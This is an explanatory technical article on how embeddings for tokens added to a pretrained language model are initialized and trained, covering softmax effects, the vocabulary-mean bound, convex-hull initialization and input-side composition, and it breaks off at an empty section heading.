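# Initializing and learning embeddings for tokens added to a pretrained language model

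## How a language model reads and writes a token

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and sometimes single bytes. Developers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins, and training sets the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that represent each token inside the model. Vocabulary expansion means adding tokens afterwards, for example medical terms or words from a language that the original list covers badly. The new tokens have no vectors, so developers have to choose starting values, train them on text, and decide how much of the rest of the model to train along with them.

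*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the term pretraining for the long phase in which a model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. Continued pretraining resumes this process on new text with a model that has already been pretrained. Freezing part of a model means holding its parameters fixed while others train.

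### From a string to three vectors

A separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm that starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into one token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words become single tokens, and the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain that rare words are split into several, in the extreme case into individual characters or bytes.

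*Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) uses the example of "palatable", a rarer word that the original tokenizer splits into "pal", "at" and "able", none of which relates to taste. These are its subtokens, the pieces into which the original tokenizer splits a string that may later become a token of its own.

The model stores each token's input embedding as a row in a large matrix, and it begins reading a token by copying that row. In the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. Current models are much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of 248,077 entries, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) puts its input matrix at about 1.27 billion parameters, or some 5,100 numbers per token. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so the row for "able"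 is the same whatever comes before it.

### Through the layers

Three vectors now enter the first layer, one at each text position. The hidden state at a position is the vector the model holds there after a given layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer changes the hidden state through two operations. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the equations for both.

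Attention moves information between positions. In its simplest form, with one attention head and leaving out a final matrix multiplication, the result at position $i$ is a weighted sum

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from position $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. A weight is large when a "query" vector computed at position $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at position $j$. The feed-forward layer then passes each position through a small two-layer network of its own, with no exchange between positions. Neither operation replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to it:

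$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(x)), \qquad h = x' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{LayerNorm}(x'))$$

A small model repeats this a dozen times and a large one about a hundred times, with different parameters at each layer.

The condition $j \le i$ means that attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "pal" in "palatable" can't contain information about the subtokens that follow. Information from all three subtokens can first be combined at "able". Drawing on earlier studies of model internals, Dobler and colleagues argue that the subtokens' input embeddings contain little of such a word's meaning, and that the attention and feed-forward layers construct it in a process called detokenization.

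In the equations above, LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size before each operation. Multiplying an input embedding by ten therefore barely changes what the first attention layer receives. But the enlarged embedding stays in the running sum, and whatever the layers add to it is small by comparison. So an input vector with an unusual length, or norm, can still cause problems, though less directly than an output vector can.

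### Writing a token

After the final layer, the model takes the last hidden state $h$ at the current position and compares it with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, again one row per token. The dot product of $h$ with a token's output embedding $e_w$ is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_w)}{\sum_j \exp(h \cdot e_j)}$$

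With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on every token's logit. Adding a fourth token with a logit of 0 lowers the first token's probability to 61 percent. If the fourth token's logit is 5 instead, its own probability is 93 percent. The model doesn't apply LayerNorm to an output embedding before computing its logit, so doubling the embedding's length doubles the logit.

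A model needs three rounds of this process to write "palatable". It picks "pal", appends it to the text, runs the layers again, picks "at", and then does the same for "able". The probability of the word is the product of the three tokens' probabilities.

Input and output embeddings do different jobs but have the same shape, and many models use a single matrix for both. These models are called tied, and models with two separate matrices are called untied. GPT-2 is tied. Among more recent models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Size explains much of the pattern, because a second matrix takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large model's. In the Qwen3 family, according to the table in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026), models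 up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those from 8 billion upwards are untied.

Although tying saves parameters, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) recommends untying wherever the parameter budget permits. It found that training signals from the output side dominate early in a tied matrix's training, which leaves the rows better suited to scoring predictions than to feeding the first layers. Tying also means that improving a new token's vector for one use can harm it for the other. Dobler and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.2-3B when they trained new vectors as inputs without limiting their length. One vector grew so long that the model, which also used it as an output row, generated that token every time. The same procedure worked on an instruction-tuned version of the model, which is also tied, so tying does not always cause this failure.

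### What a new token changes

If "palatable" becomes a token, the tokenizer produces one token for the word instead of three. The input matrix gains a row, and so does the output matrix if the model is untied. The attention and feed-forward layers keep the same parameters because, as *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) points out, only the tokenizer and the two sets of embeddings depend on the vocabulary. Adding only the input row creates a token that the model can read but never write.

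Adding tokens lets the model represent the same text with fewer of them, which is often the reason for adding them. When Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral-7B, the token count on Arabic test questions fell by 36 percent. They estimate that this reduces computation by up to half, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. However, the model has to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary each time it writes one, so a larger vocabulary slows every step, noticeably so on a phone. Added tokens can also cause a word to be split into more pieces, because common software gives them priority over the original merges. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment". After "elop" is added to its vocabulary, it may split the same word into "de", "v", "elop" and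 "ment".

The layers used to receive three vectors they had been trained with and combine them over several steps. Now they receive one vector, at one position, that they were not trained with. Any information that attention used to gather from "pal" and "at" must either be in the new vector already or come from somewhere else.

Two simple starting values are common in the literature. The vocabulary mean is the average of all existing embeddings, sometimes with a little random noise added. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) notes that it is now the default in Hugging Face Transformers, the most widely used software library for these models. The subtoken mean is the average of the embeddings of the new token's own subtokens, here "pal", "at" and "able". *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), which adds specialist vocabulary to models that summarize technical text, uses the subtoken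 mean for both matrices. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) average the subtoken embeddings rather than summing them, to keep the norm of a new row comparable to that of existing rows. The norm of a sum tends to grow with the number of subtokens, while the norm of an average can never exceed the largest norm among the embeddings averaged. They claim only that the average is a sensible place to start training, not that it matches the model's internal representation of the word.

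### Why developers add tokens

Language coverage is the most common reason. BPE gives whole tokens to strings that are frequent in its sample, and the samples lean heavily towards English and other languages in the Latin script. Mehta and colleagues measured the effect for Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokenizer on SIB-200, a collection of the same texts in many languages. Odia, an Indian language with its own script that the model officially supports, needed 9.79 times as many tokens as English, despite a similar number of characters. The newer Qwen3.5 does better on several languages, but the gap for non-Latin scripts remains. Since providers commonly charge by the token and models generate one token at a time, speakers of these languages pay more and wait longer for the same answer.

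Smith and colleagues at Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary of a production model, from about 65,000 tokens to about 125,000. The model has 8 billion parameters and is meant to run on users' own devices. The new tokenizer encodes Hindi in 2.4 times fewer tokens than the old one and Thai in 4.0 times fewer. After allowing for the larger output matrix, they estimate that the model writes the languages that gained most 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character. The model's input and output embeddings are tied, so each new row is used for both reading and writing. They first trained only the new rows, then continued pre-training the whole model.

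Specialist text raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Biomedical terms are long, rare on the general web and very frequent in biomedical documents, so researchers often use them to test new embeddings. Names in fiction can also be a problem. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Frodo" into three pieces, which is inconvenient for a model meant to work on *The Lord of the Rings*.

Some new tokens can't be split into meaningful subtokens whose embeddings could be averaged. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the new tokens are codes for items in a catalogue, and the model recommends an item by generating its code.

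### Two separate problems

A new token can cause problems both when the model reads it and when the model predicts the next token. The output problem can damage predictions the model already made well. Once the new token has an output row, it gets a logit in every context and takes probability from every other token, even where the new word doesn't fit. In Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a 2021 post, John Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 with small random vectors and asked it to continue a sentence about why dogs are great. It produced a string of "Aragorn" with one "Frodo" in it. The prompt contained none of the new words, so the error wasn't in how the model read it.

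The input problem begins only when the new token appears in the text. The layers must then produce useful hidden states from an unfamiliar vector, both at that position and at every later position that attends to it. The analysis in Hewitt's post holds only for text up to the first new word, and Hewitt warns that the model's behaviour after that is hard to predict.

Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the other. Initializing every new token to the vocabulary mean, without noise, keeps the new tokens from taking too much probability from the old ones, but it also gives them all the same input embedding, so the layers cannot distinguish "palatable" from "Lothlorien". Conversely, a good input embedding will not make the model write a new token in the right places if the token's output row is poor.

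The input problem is harder to reason about because it depends on what the layers can already do. When a trained model reads "pal", "at" and "able", its layers combine them into a usable representation of "palatable". There may be a single input vector that triggers the same later processing, in which case adding the token means finding that vector, and the layers can stay frozen. Some tokens may have no such vector, such as words of a language the model has barely learned or codes that had no meaning until someone assigned one. Those would need continued pre-training of the layers. The question is how much of a new token's meaning can be composed from features the model already has, and when the layers need retraining.

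## Output predictions: why random vectors fail and averages are safe

When John Hewitt's expanded GPT-2 wrote "Aragorn" over and over, the logits of the old tokens were unchanged. Only the softmax denominator had changed, because it now included three extra terms. In his Stanford NLP post, Hewitt calculates how much an extra term can distort the model's predictions.

### One more term in the denominator

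Let $n$ be the number of old tokens and $Z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(h \cdot e_j)$ the old denominator. A single new token with output embedding $e_{new}$ changes the probability of an old token $w$ to

$$p'(w) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_w)}{Z + \exp(h \cdot e_{new})} = p(w) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \exp(h \cdot e_{new})/Z}$$

The last factor is the same for every old token, so they all lose the same proportion of their probability, and their order and relative odds don't change. The new token gets all the probability they lose.

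Hewitt measures the change with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of $p(w)/p'(w)$ over the old distribution. Since that ratio doesn't depend on $w$, the average is just the logarithm of one number:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{p'(w)} = \log\left(1 + \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_{new})}{Z}\right)$$

A new token that takes 10 percent of the probability causes a divergence of about 0.1 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and one that takes 99 percent causes a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

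### Why a vector near zero can win

The simplest case is a new output embedding of all zeros. Its dot product with any hidden state is 0, so it adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator in every context, and the divergence is $\log(1 + 1/Z)$. This is small only when $Z$ is much larger than 1.

Pretraining does nothing to keep $Z$ large. Subtracting 30 from every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. A model can therefore finish pretraining with all its logits far below zero and still predict text well. Hewitt guesses that this is an accident of optimization and notes that most models don't end up this way.

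Suppose that in some context all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens have a logit of -30. Then $Z = 50{,}257 \times e^{-30}$, about $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$. A new token initialized to the zero vector has a logit of 0, so it gets all but about five billionths of the probability, and the divergence is 19 nats. The old tokens keep their relative probabilities, but the model will practically never sample one.

Small random vectors behave in much the same way. If each entry has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new token's logit has standard deviation $\sigma \lVert h \rVert$, where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and a hidden state of length 100, the logit usually falls within a few units of zero, still far above -30.

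Hewitt checked how often this happens by computing the divergence, $\log(1 + 1/Z)$, for each prefix in a sample of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2 small, the divergence was near zero for some prefixes and very large for many others. Some values of $Z$ were so close to zero that the calculation failed, so he added $10^{-30}$ to each. This caps the measured divergence at about 69 nats, and his histogram has a bar of prefixes at that value. In GPT-2 large, the divergence was near zero for every prefix, and that model doesn't fall into repeating the new tokens.

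Google's Gemma-2b had the same problem. Posting as johnhew in *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary*, Hewitt told Gemma's developers that the model gave nearly all probability to newly added tokens, so fine-tuning began with a huge loss. A member of the Gemma team wondered whether the model's vocabulary of 256,000 made things worse. But at the same logits, a larger vocabulary increases $Z$ and so reduces the new token's share. The team member also mentioned sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens, which could make things worse because it discards most of the old tokens and keeps the new one.

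### The averaging bound

Hewitt avoids this by setting the new embedding to the vocabulary mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j$. The dot product of $h$ with an average is the average of the dot products, so the new token's logit equals the average old logit. If pretraining has pushed all the old logits down by 30, the new one starts 30 lower too.

The proof that this is safe takes one step. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, one that curves upwards as the exponential does, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. Hence

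$$\exp(h \cdot \mu) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h \cdot e_j\right) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(h \cdot e_j) = \frac{Z}{n}$$

Putting this into the earlier formulas gives the new token a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$ and a divergence of at most $\log(1 + 1/n)$. For GPT-2, the divergence bound is about 0.00002 nats. Both bounds hold for any $h$, so they apply to any model of this form and any context made of old tokens.

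The final result is an upper bound, although the post writes it as an equality. The two sides are equal only when all the old logits are the same, as in the example with logits of -30, where a new token initialized to the vocabulary mean gets exactly 1/50,258 of the probability. The table compares the vocabulary mean with the zero vector for several values of that shared logit.

| Logit of every old token | $Z$ | Share taken by a zero vector | Share taken by the vocabulary mean |
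|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,257 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| -10 | 2.3 | 30% | 0.002% |
| -20 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.002% |
| -30 | 0.0000000047 | over 99.9999% | 0.002% |

When the logits differ, a new token at the vocabulary mean gets less probability than the limit. In the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the new token has a logit of 1 and gets 20 percent, below the limit of 25 percent. If one of GPT-2's tokens has a logit 20 above all the rest, the new token gets about two billionths.

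By the same steps, $k$ new tokens that all start at the mean add at most $kZ/n$ to the denominator, so the divergence is at most $\log(1 + k/n)$. For 25,600 tokens added to a vocabulary of 131,072, this limit is about 0.18 nats, and the new tokens together could take up to 16 percent of the probability. If the expansion doubles the vocabulary, they could take up to half. Averaging is close to harmless for a few hundred tokens, but the guarantee is much weaker for a large expansion. The actual change in the model's predictions depends on how spread out its logits are.

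### Gradients and the fine-tuning test

Hewitt concludes that a low starting probability for a new token doesn't make the gradient explode or vanish. The gradient is the vector along which training adjusts the new embedding. When the new token is the correct next token, the gradient of the loss is $-(1 - p)h$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token and $h$ is the hidden state. As $p$ approaches zero, the gradient's length approaches $\lVert h \rVert$. Hewitt's post gives the limit as 1, which is right only for hidden states of length 1, but his conclusion still holds.

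When an old token is correct, the gradient for the new embedding is $p \cdot h$, where $p$ is the new token's probability and $h$ is the current hidden state. If random initialization makes $p$ close to 1, every ordinary word in the training text pushes the new embedding away from $h$ at nearly full strength. This fits Hewitt's observation that the first training steps only remove probability from the new words. If the new embedding starts at the vocabulary mean, the push has at most $1/(n+1)$ of that strength.

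To test whether this affects training, he chose 100 words that are frequent in WikiText but that GPT-2's tokenizer splits, and added them to four models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, and a 125-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. He initialized the new embeddings with small random noise, with zeros, or with the vocabulary mean plus slight noise. He fine-tuned each model for 500 steps and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, every 20 steps. Three of the models adapted faster when the new embeddings started near the mean. In GPT-2 large, the choice of initialization made no difference.

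The analysis predicted that random and zero vectors would do no harm in GPT-2 large, because its $Z$ was never small, and they didn't. The vocabulary mean didn't help GPT-2 large either, so the gain in the other three models seems to come from avoiding the initial damage rather than from useful information about the 100 words. The test is small, though, with one kind of text and a short training run.

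### The noisy version in common software

Hewitt also offers a randomized version for people who add many words at once. It draws each new embedding from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the old embeddings, so the noise points mostly in directions where those embeddings already vary. He doesn't think the noise is necessary and states that the bound no longer holds with it, though it seems fine in practice.

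The size of the noise matters a lot. His formula uses $\Sigma$ itself, but his code multiplies it by $10^{-5}$. With $\Sigma$ unscaled, the noise gives the new token's logit a variance of $h^\top \Sigma h$, the same as the variance of the old logits in that context, so the new logit is a random draw with the same mean and spread as the old ones. If the old logits have a standard deviation of 3, a new token whose logit is one standard deviation above the mean has 20 times the weight it would have at the mean. With the factor of $10^{-5}$, the typical shift is about 0.01, which changes the weight by about 1 percent. The scaled version is effectively the vocabulary mean plus enough noise to make the new vectors differ.

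Hugging Face Transformers adopted this approach three years after the post, according to its October 2024 release notes, *pypi transformers 4.46.0*. When embeddings are resized, the library now by default draws the new ones from a normal distribution with the old embeddings' mean and covariance, though users can switch back to the older method, which is centred on zero. The library's documentation page, *Models*, links to Hewitt's post and states that the added embeddings "won't" affect the probabilities of generated tokens. This is too strong, because even using the exact mean lowers every old probability slightly. The page also doesn't mention any scaling of the covariance.

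The *resize_token_embeddings* function in PyTorch's torchtune library sets new embeddings to the mean of the existing ones, with no mention of added noise. The bound applies to it as proved, but all new tokens start with identical vectors.

### Any weighted average will do, for greedy decoding

The vocabulary mean is one of many safe starting points. In *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024) call an initialization "good" if greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the same next token in the expanded model as in the original after any text made of old tokens. Their main theorem is that an initialization is good if every new output embedding lies in the convex hull of the old ones, the set of all weighted averages whose weights are non-negative and add up to one.

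The reason is short. If $y = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j$ is such an average, then

$$h \cdot y = \sum_j \alpha_j (h \cdot e_j) \le \max_j \, (h \cdot e_j)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The new token's logit never exceeds the best old token's, so the best old token still wins. The vocabulary mean and the subtoken mean both lie in the hull.

They also prove the converse, that a vector must lie in the hull if its logit never exceeds the largest old logit for any conceivable hidden state $h$. If the vector were outside the hull, a plane would separate the two, and an $h$ perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward the vector's side, would give the vector a larger logit than any old token. But a real model produces only some of the conceivable hidden states, so a vector outside the hull may still be harmless in practice.

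This geometry also explains the failure Hewitt described. If $Z$ is below 1 in some context, every old logit there must be negative. The zero vector's logit is 0, which is higher than all of them, so the zero vector lies outside the hull. In GPT-2 small, $Z$ is below 1 in many contexts.

The theorem covers only greedy decoding. Suppose a developer adds nine new tokens and gives each the same embedding as "the", which lies in the hull. In a context where the original model was nearly certain of "the", the ten tokens now tie, and a model that samples from its probabilities writes one of the new tokens about nine times out of ten. Even under greedy decoding, the theorem then holds only if the decoder breaks ties in favour of old tokens.

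For sampling, Jensen's inequality gives a more useful limit: $\exp(h \cdot y)/Z$ is at most $\sum_j \alpha_j p(j)$, the weighted average of the old probabilities of the tokens averaged into $y$. With the subtoken mean, the limit for "palatable" is the average probability of "pal", "at" and "able". After "reli", a model might give "able" a probability of 90 percent and the other two almost nothing, so the new token could get up to 23 percent after renormalization. Its probability will usually be far lower, because the low logits of "pal" and "at" reduce its logit. Still, the subtoken mean doesn't guarantee a limit of $1/(n+1)$ in every context, as the vocabulary mean does.

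### Constrained Word2Vec and the 2024 experiments

The hull contains infinitely many points, and Mundra and colleagues propose Constrained Word2Vec to choose among them. It writes the new embeddings as $WE$, where $E$ holds the old embeddings and each row of $W$ holds one new token's weights. A softmax over each row makes the weights positive and sum to one, so each new embedding stays inside the hull. Training adjusts only $W$, using skip-gram, a method from Word2Vec that adjusts a word's vector to predict the words around it. If the model's input and output embeddings are untied, the method learns a separate $W$ for each. The training data were 2 million tokens of text per target language, plus bilingual dictionaries linking those languages to English.

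They tested Constrained Word2Vec on two mainly English models, Meta's LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that reads a whole passage at once and doesn't generate text. They expanded both vocabularies to 57,000 tokens to cover Hindi, Tamil, Russian and German. This reduced LLaMA2's token count by a factor of 4.5 for Tamil and 2.6 for Hindi, but didn't change it for German. They compared Constrained Word2Vec with five alternatives: the exact vocabulary mean, the mean with noise from the full covariance ("multivariate", scaled by $10^{-5}$), the mean with separate unscaled noise in each dimension ("univariate"), random vectors centred on zero, and OFA, an earlier method that builds weighted averages from multilingual word vectors.

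These are the LLaMA2 scores before any further training, with four worked examples in each prompt. The translation score, chrF, measures the overlap between the character sequences in the model's output and those in a reference translation.

| Starting vectors | English question answering | Question answering, average of five languages | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
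| Constrained Word2Vec | 77.7 | 35.8 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| OFA | 76.0 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 16.2 |
| Vocabulary mean | 77.4 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| Multivariate | 77.5 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| Univariate | 77.4 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random vectors destroyed LLaMA2's ability to answer questions, even in English. The original model and the versions initialized with weighted averages all continued "I don't want to eat" with "the same thing every day", while the randomly initialized version produced gibberish. Random vectors did no comparable harm in RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, the randomly initialized version scored 85.8 percent on an English test of reasoning about sentence pairs, within the 85.5 to 86.0 range of the other methods. Hewitt's analysis would predict this, because these RoBERTa tasks don't require the model to write tokens and so don't use the new output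 rows.

Lying inside the hull is sufficient but not necessary, as the univariate result illustrates. Mundra and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to check whether a noisy vector lies inside it. They scaled down the multivariate noise to make this likely but left the univariate noise at full size, and the model's English scores were just as good with the univariate noise. The paper's introduction and conclusion group the multivariate method with those that ensure a vector lies inside the hull, but its appendix does not support that guarantee.

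The team continued pre-training on 2.5 billion tokens, a fifth of them English. In RoBERTa, the vocabulary mean and multivariate initializations soon caught up with the more elaborate methods, while the univariate and random ones stayed behind. In LLaMA2, Constrained Word2Vec and OFA kept an advantage over the simpler methods in translation, question answering and summarization. RoBERTa's English scores also fell early in this training before recovering, whichever initialization it had. The theorem doesn't rule out this drop, because it covers only the model before training begins, and training changes both the layers and the embeddings.

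### The reading side

Neither proof limits how the hidden states change once a new token appears in the text. Like Hewitt, Mundra and colleagues initialize new embeddings the same way in the input and output matrices, but their theorem gives no reason to expect the layers to process a weighted average of input embeddings as the intended word.

The hull inequality holds for every possible hidden state, including those that follow a new token. Ties aside, a model that decodes greedily therefore can't write any new token until training has moved its output row, and until then the new tokens' output embeddings have no effect on what it writes. The vocabulary mean and Constrained Word2Vec both place new embeddings inside the hull. If the team decoded greedily, the whole difference between their scores in the table for translation into English, 16.2 against 27.3, comes from the input vectors and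 how the layers processed them. Dobler and colleagues train a new input vector to reproduce the hidden states that the original subtokens give.

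## Input vectors: in what sense a new token is made of old ones

Constrained Word2Vec builds each new embedding as a weighted average of old ones, and the subtoken mean does the same with equal weights. Both suggest that a new token can be a composition of features the model already has. This claim can mean four things, one of which is true of any vector.

### Four meanings of composition

A linear combination is a sum of old embeddings with any coefficients, including negative ones. GPT-2 small's 50,257 embeddings normally span all 768 dimensions, so any new vector, including the random ones that made Hewitt's model repeat "Aragorn", is a linear combination of them. The coefficients aren't unique, because 50,257 unknowns have to satisfy only 768 equations.

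A convex combination of the old embeddings must lie in their convex hull. This limits the new vector's distance from the vocabulary mean more than its direction, because the mean normally lies in the hull's interior and the hull therefore extends some distance from it in every direction.

A sparse combination uses only a few old embeddings, which must mean far fewer than 768, because any 768 linearly independent embeddings can be combined to produce every vector in the space. If the number is small enough, it is a strong claim that a new vector is such a combination. If the old embeddings pointed in random directions, the best match among all 50,257 would account for only about 2.5 percent of a random new vector's squared length.

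In the last sense, which is functional, a new token is made of old ones if its vector contains features that later layers already use. A feature here is a pattern in the vector that some attention head or feed-forward unit responds to. What matters is the computation the vector triggers, and its position relative to the old embeddings doesn't determine that. Even a sparse average of old embeddings can trigger the wrong computation, and the right one can come from a vector outside their hull. Functional composition is the only kind that would let the layers stay frozen.

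### What the first layer does with an average

The first layer normalizes the new embedding and multiplies the result $\hat{x}$ by three matrices, giving a query $W_Q\hat{x}$, a key $W_K\hat{x}$ and a value $W_V\hat{x}$. These maps are linear, so they preserve averages. Without normalization, the key of the subtoken mean would be the average of the subtokens' keys.

An averaged input vector can receive too little attention because attention exponentiates the score between a query and a key. Suppose a later word's query has a score of 6 with the key of "pal" and scores of 0 with the keys of "at" and "able". Before the softmax divides by the total, the three positions have a combined weight of $e^6 + 1 + 1$, about 405. The average score is 2. Normalization rescales the averaged vector to standard length, which raises the score to about 3.5 if the three embeddings are equally long and roughly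 orthogonal. The new token's weight is then about 32, or 8 percent of the subtokens' combined weight. Jensen's inequality causes this drop, just as it kept averaged output vectors from taking too much probability.

The feed-forward step is nonlinear too. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, write it for a vector $x$ at one position as

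$$x + W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where the maximum applies to each number separately. Many models use a smoother function, with much the same effect. Take a unit that receives 3 from "pal" and -2 from each of the other two subtokens. Its outputs are 3, 0 and 0, which average to 1. Given the averaged input, it receives -1/3 and outputs 0, so the response to "pal" disappears.

Even so, the average keeps information that the layers can use. If three embeddings are orthogonal and equal in length, their average has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, while a random vector's cosine with any given embedding would be close to zero. Units that respond strongly to one subtoken may therefore still respond to the average.

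### Order and length

The subtoken mean ignores order. If a tokenizer splits "hangover" into "hang" and "over", and "overhang" into "over" and "hang", both new tokens start with the same vector. The original model could tell the two words apart because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and because the model also receives position information. The expanded model can't distinguish them until training separates their vectors, which it can do because the words appear in different contexts. Giving the first subtoken a larger weight than the second would separate the vectors from the start, but it wouldn't reproduce the processing the original model used to combine the subtokens.

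Averaging also shortens vectors. For three orthogonal embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of norm $r$,

$$\left\lVert \frac{a+b+c}{3} \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{3r^2}}{3} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58\,r$$

Real embeddings often share a common component, so averaging them loses less length than it would if they were orthogonal. If three embeddings of norm $r$ have a pairwise cosine of 0.3, their average has a norm of $0.73r$. Smith and colleagues chose averaging over summing because of length, but when the three embeddings are orthogonal, the sum is too long by a factor of 1.73 and the average is too short by the same factor.

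Normalization corrects the shortfall in length before the first attention operation, but the running sum still contains the shorter vector. Whatever the layers add to that sum is therefore up to 1.73 times as large relative to the embedding as it would be with a vector of norm $r$. Developers can correct the length by rescaling, but this does not restore the lost order.

### New tokens as states in a Markov chain

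*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) models composition mathematically. It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each token is a state, and its row in a transition matrix lists the probabilities of the tokens that can follow. A new token adds a row, and the model has forgotten nothing if the old rows don't change.

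Let $f$ be the function that turns the current token's embedding into a distribution over the $T$ old tokens, $E$ the matrix of old embeddings, and $q_u$ the correct distribution after a new token $u$. The paper defines the token's mapping to the old dictionary as a list of coefficients $\beta_u$ such that

$$f(E^\top \beta_u) = q_u$$

By the span argument, $E^\top\beta_u$ can be any vector, so the definition requires only that some input vector produce $q_u$. Such a vector may not exist. An embedding has a few thousand numbers at most in the models tested, while $T$ is above 100,000 in several of them, so $f$ can produce only a small part of the possible distributions. The paper assumes that $q_u$ is one of the distributions $f$ can produce. Because $f$ is nonlinear, mixing two tokens' embeddings needn't mix their next-token distributions.

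The first theorem covers a new token that behaves exactly like one old token. It gives the number of examples needed to identify that old token by comparing next-token distributions. The main theorem allows a combination of at most $s$ old embeddings. With $m$ new tokens and $N$ training sequences, the KL divergence between the correct and the learned distribution, for the worst-learned token, is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

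$$\varepsilon + C\,|\log c|\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\,\sqrt{s\log\frac{T}{cs\varepsilon} + \log\frac{m}{\delta}}$$

for whichever positive $\varepsilon$ makes this smallest. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the amount of data, and $c$ is the smallest probability, other than zero, that the model may give a token. The number of examples per new token therefore grows roughly in proportion to $s$, and only logarithmically with the old vocabulary. This is a useful result if the right combination is sparse, but the theorem takes sparsity as a premise. It also analyses a procedure that searches only among sparse combinations, whereas the experiments train every number in the new embedding freely.

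For simplicity, the analysis also assumes that new tokens appear equally often and never follow old tokens or one another. The theorem also requires $f$ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the embedding. Meyer and colleagues note that self-attention has this property only for inputs of bounded size, but the Markov analysis limits the size of the coefficients, so the assumption is defensible.

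The floor $c$ is more problematic. Pethkar and colleagues justify it by the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. But a Lipschitz function can't jump from 0 to $c$, so a token that is possible after one embedding must have a probability of at least $c$ after every embedding. If every old token is possible somewhere, $c$ can't exceed $1/T$. The number of examples needed grows roughly with $\log^2 c$, which is then at least 138 for Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens. The bound still holds, but it depends more on the vocabulary size than the paper's description suggests.

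The Markov assumption fits a transformer badly, since what follows "able" depends on whether "pal" and "at" came before it. Pethkar and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the analysis by treating each context of $K$ tokens as one state. They estimate that $m$ new tokens produce about $mb^{K-1}$ states, where $b$ is the number of plausible continuations at each step. With $b = 5$ and $K = 10$, each new token produces about two million states, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of states.

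The extension also allows different coefficients in each context, but a real model has one input embedding per token. That embedding must satisfy $f_x(e_u) = q_{u,x}$ for every context $x$ at once, where $f_x$ is the computation in context $x$. An embedding of a few thousand numbers can satisfy so many conditions only if the layers already adapt the token's features correctly to each context. This is again functional composition, which the theorem doesn't establish.

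### The operator experiment

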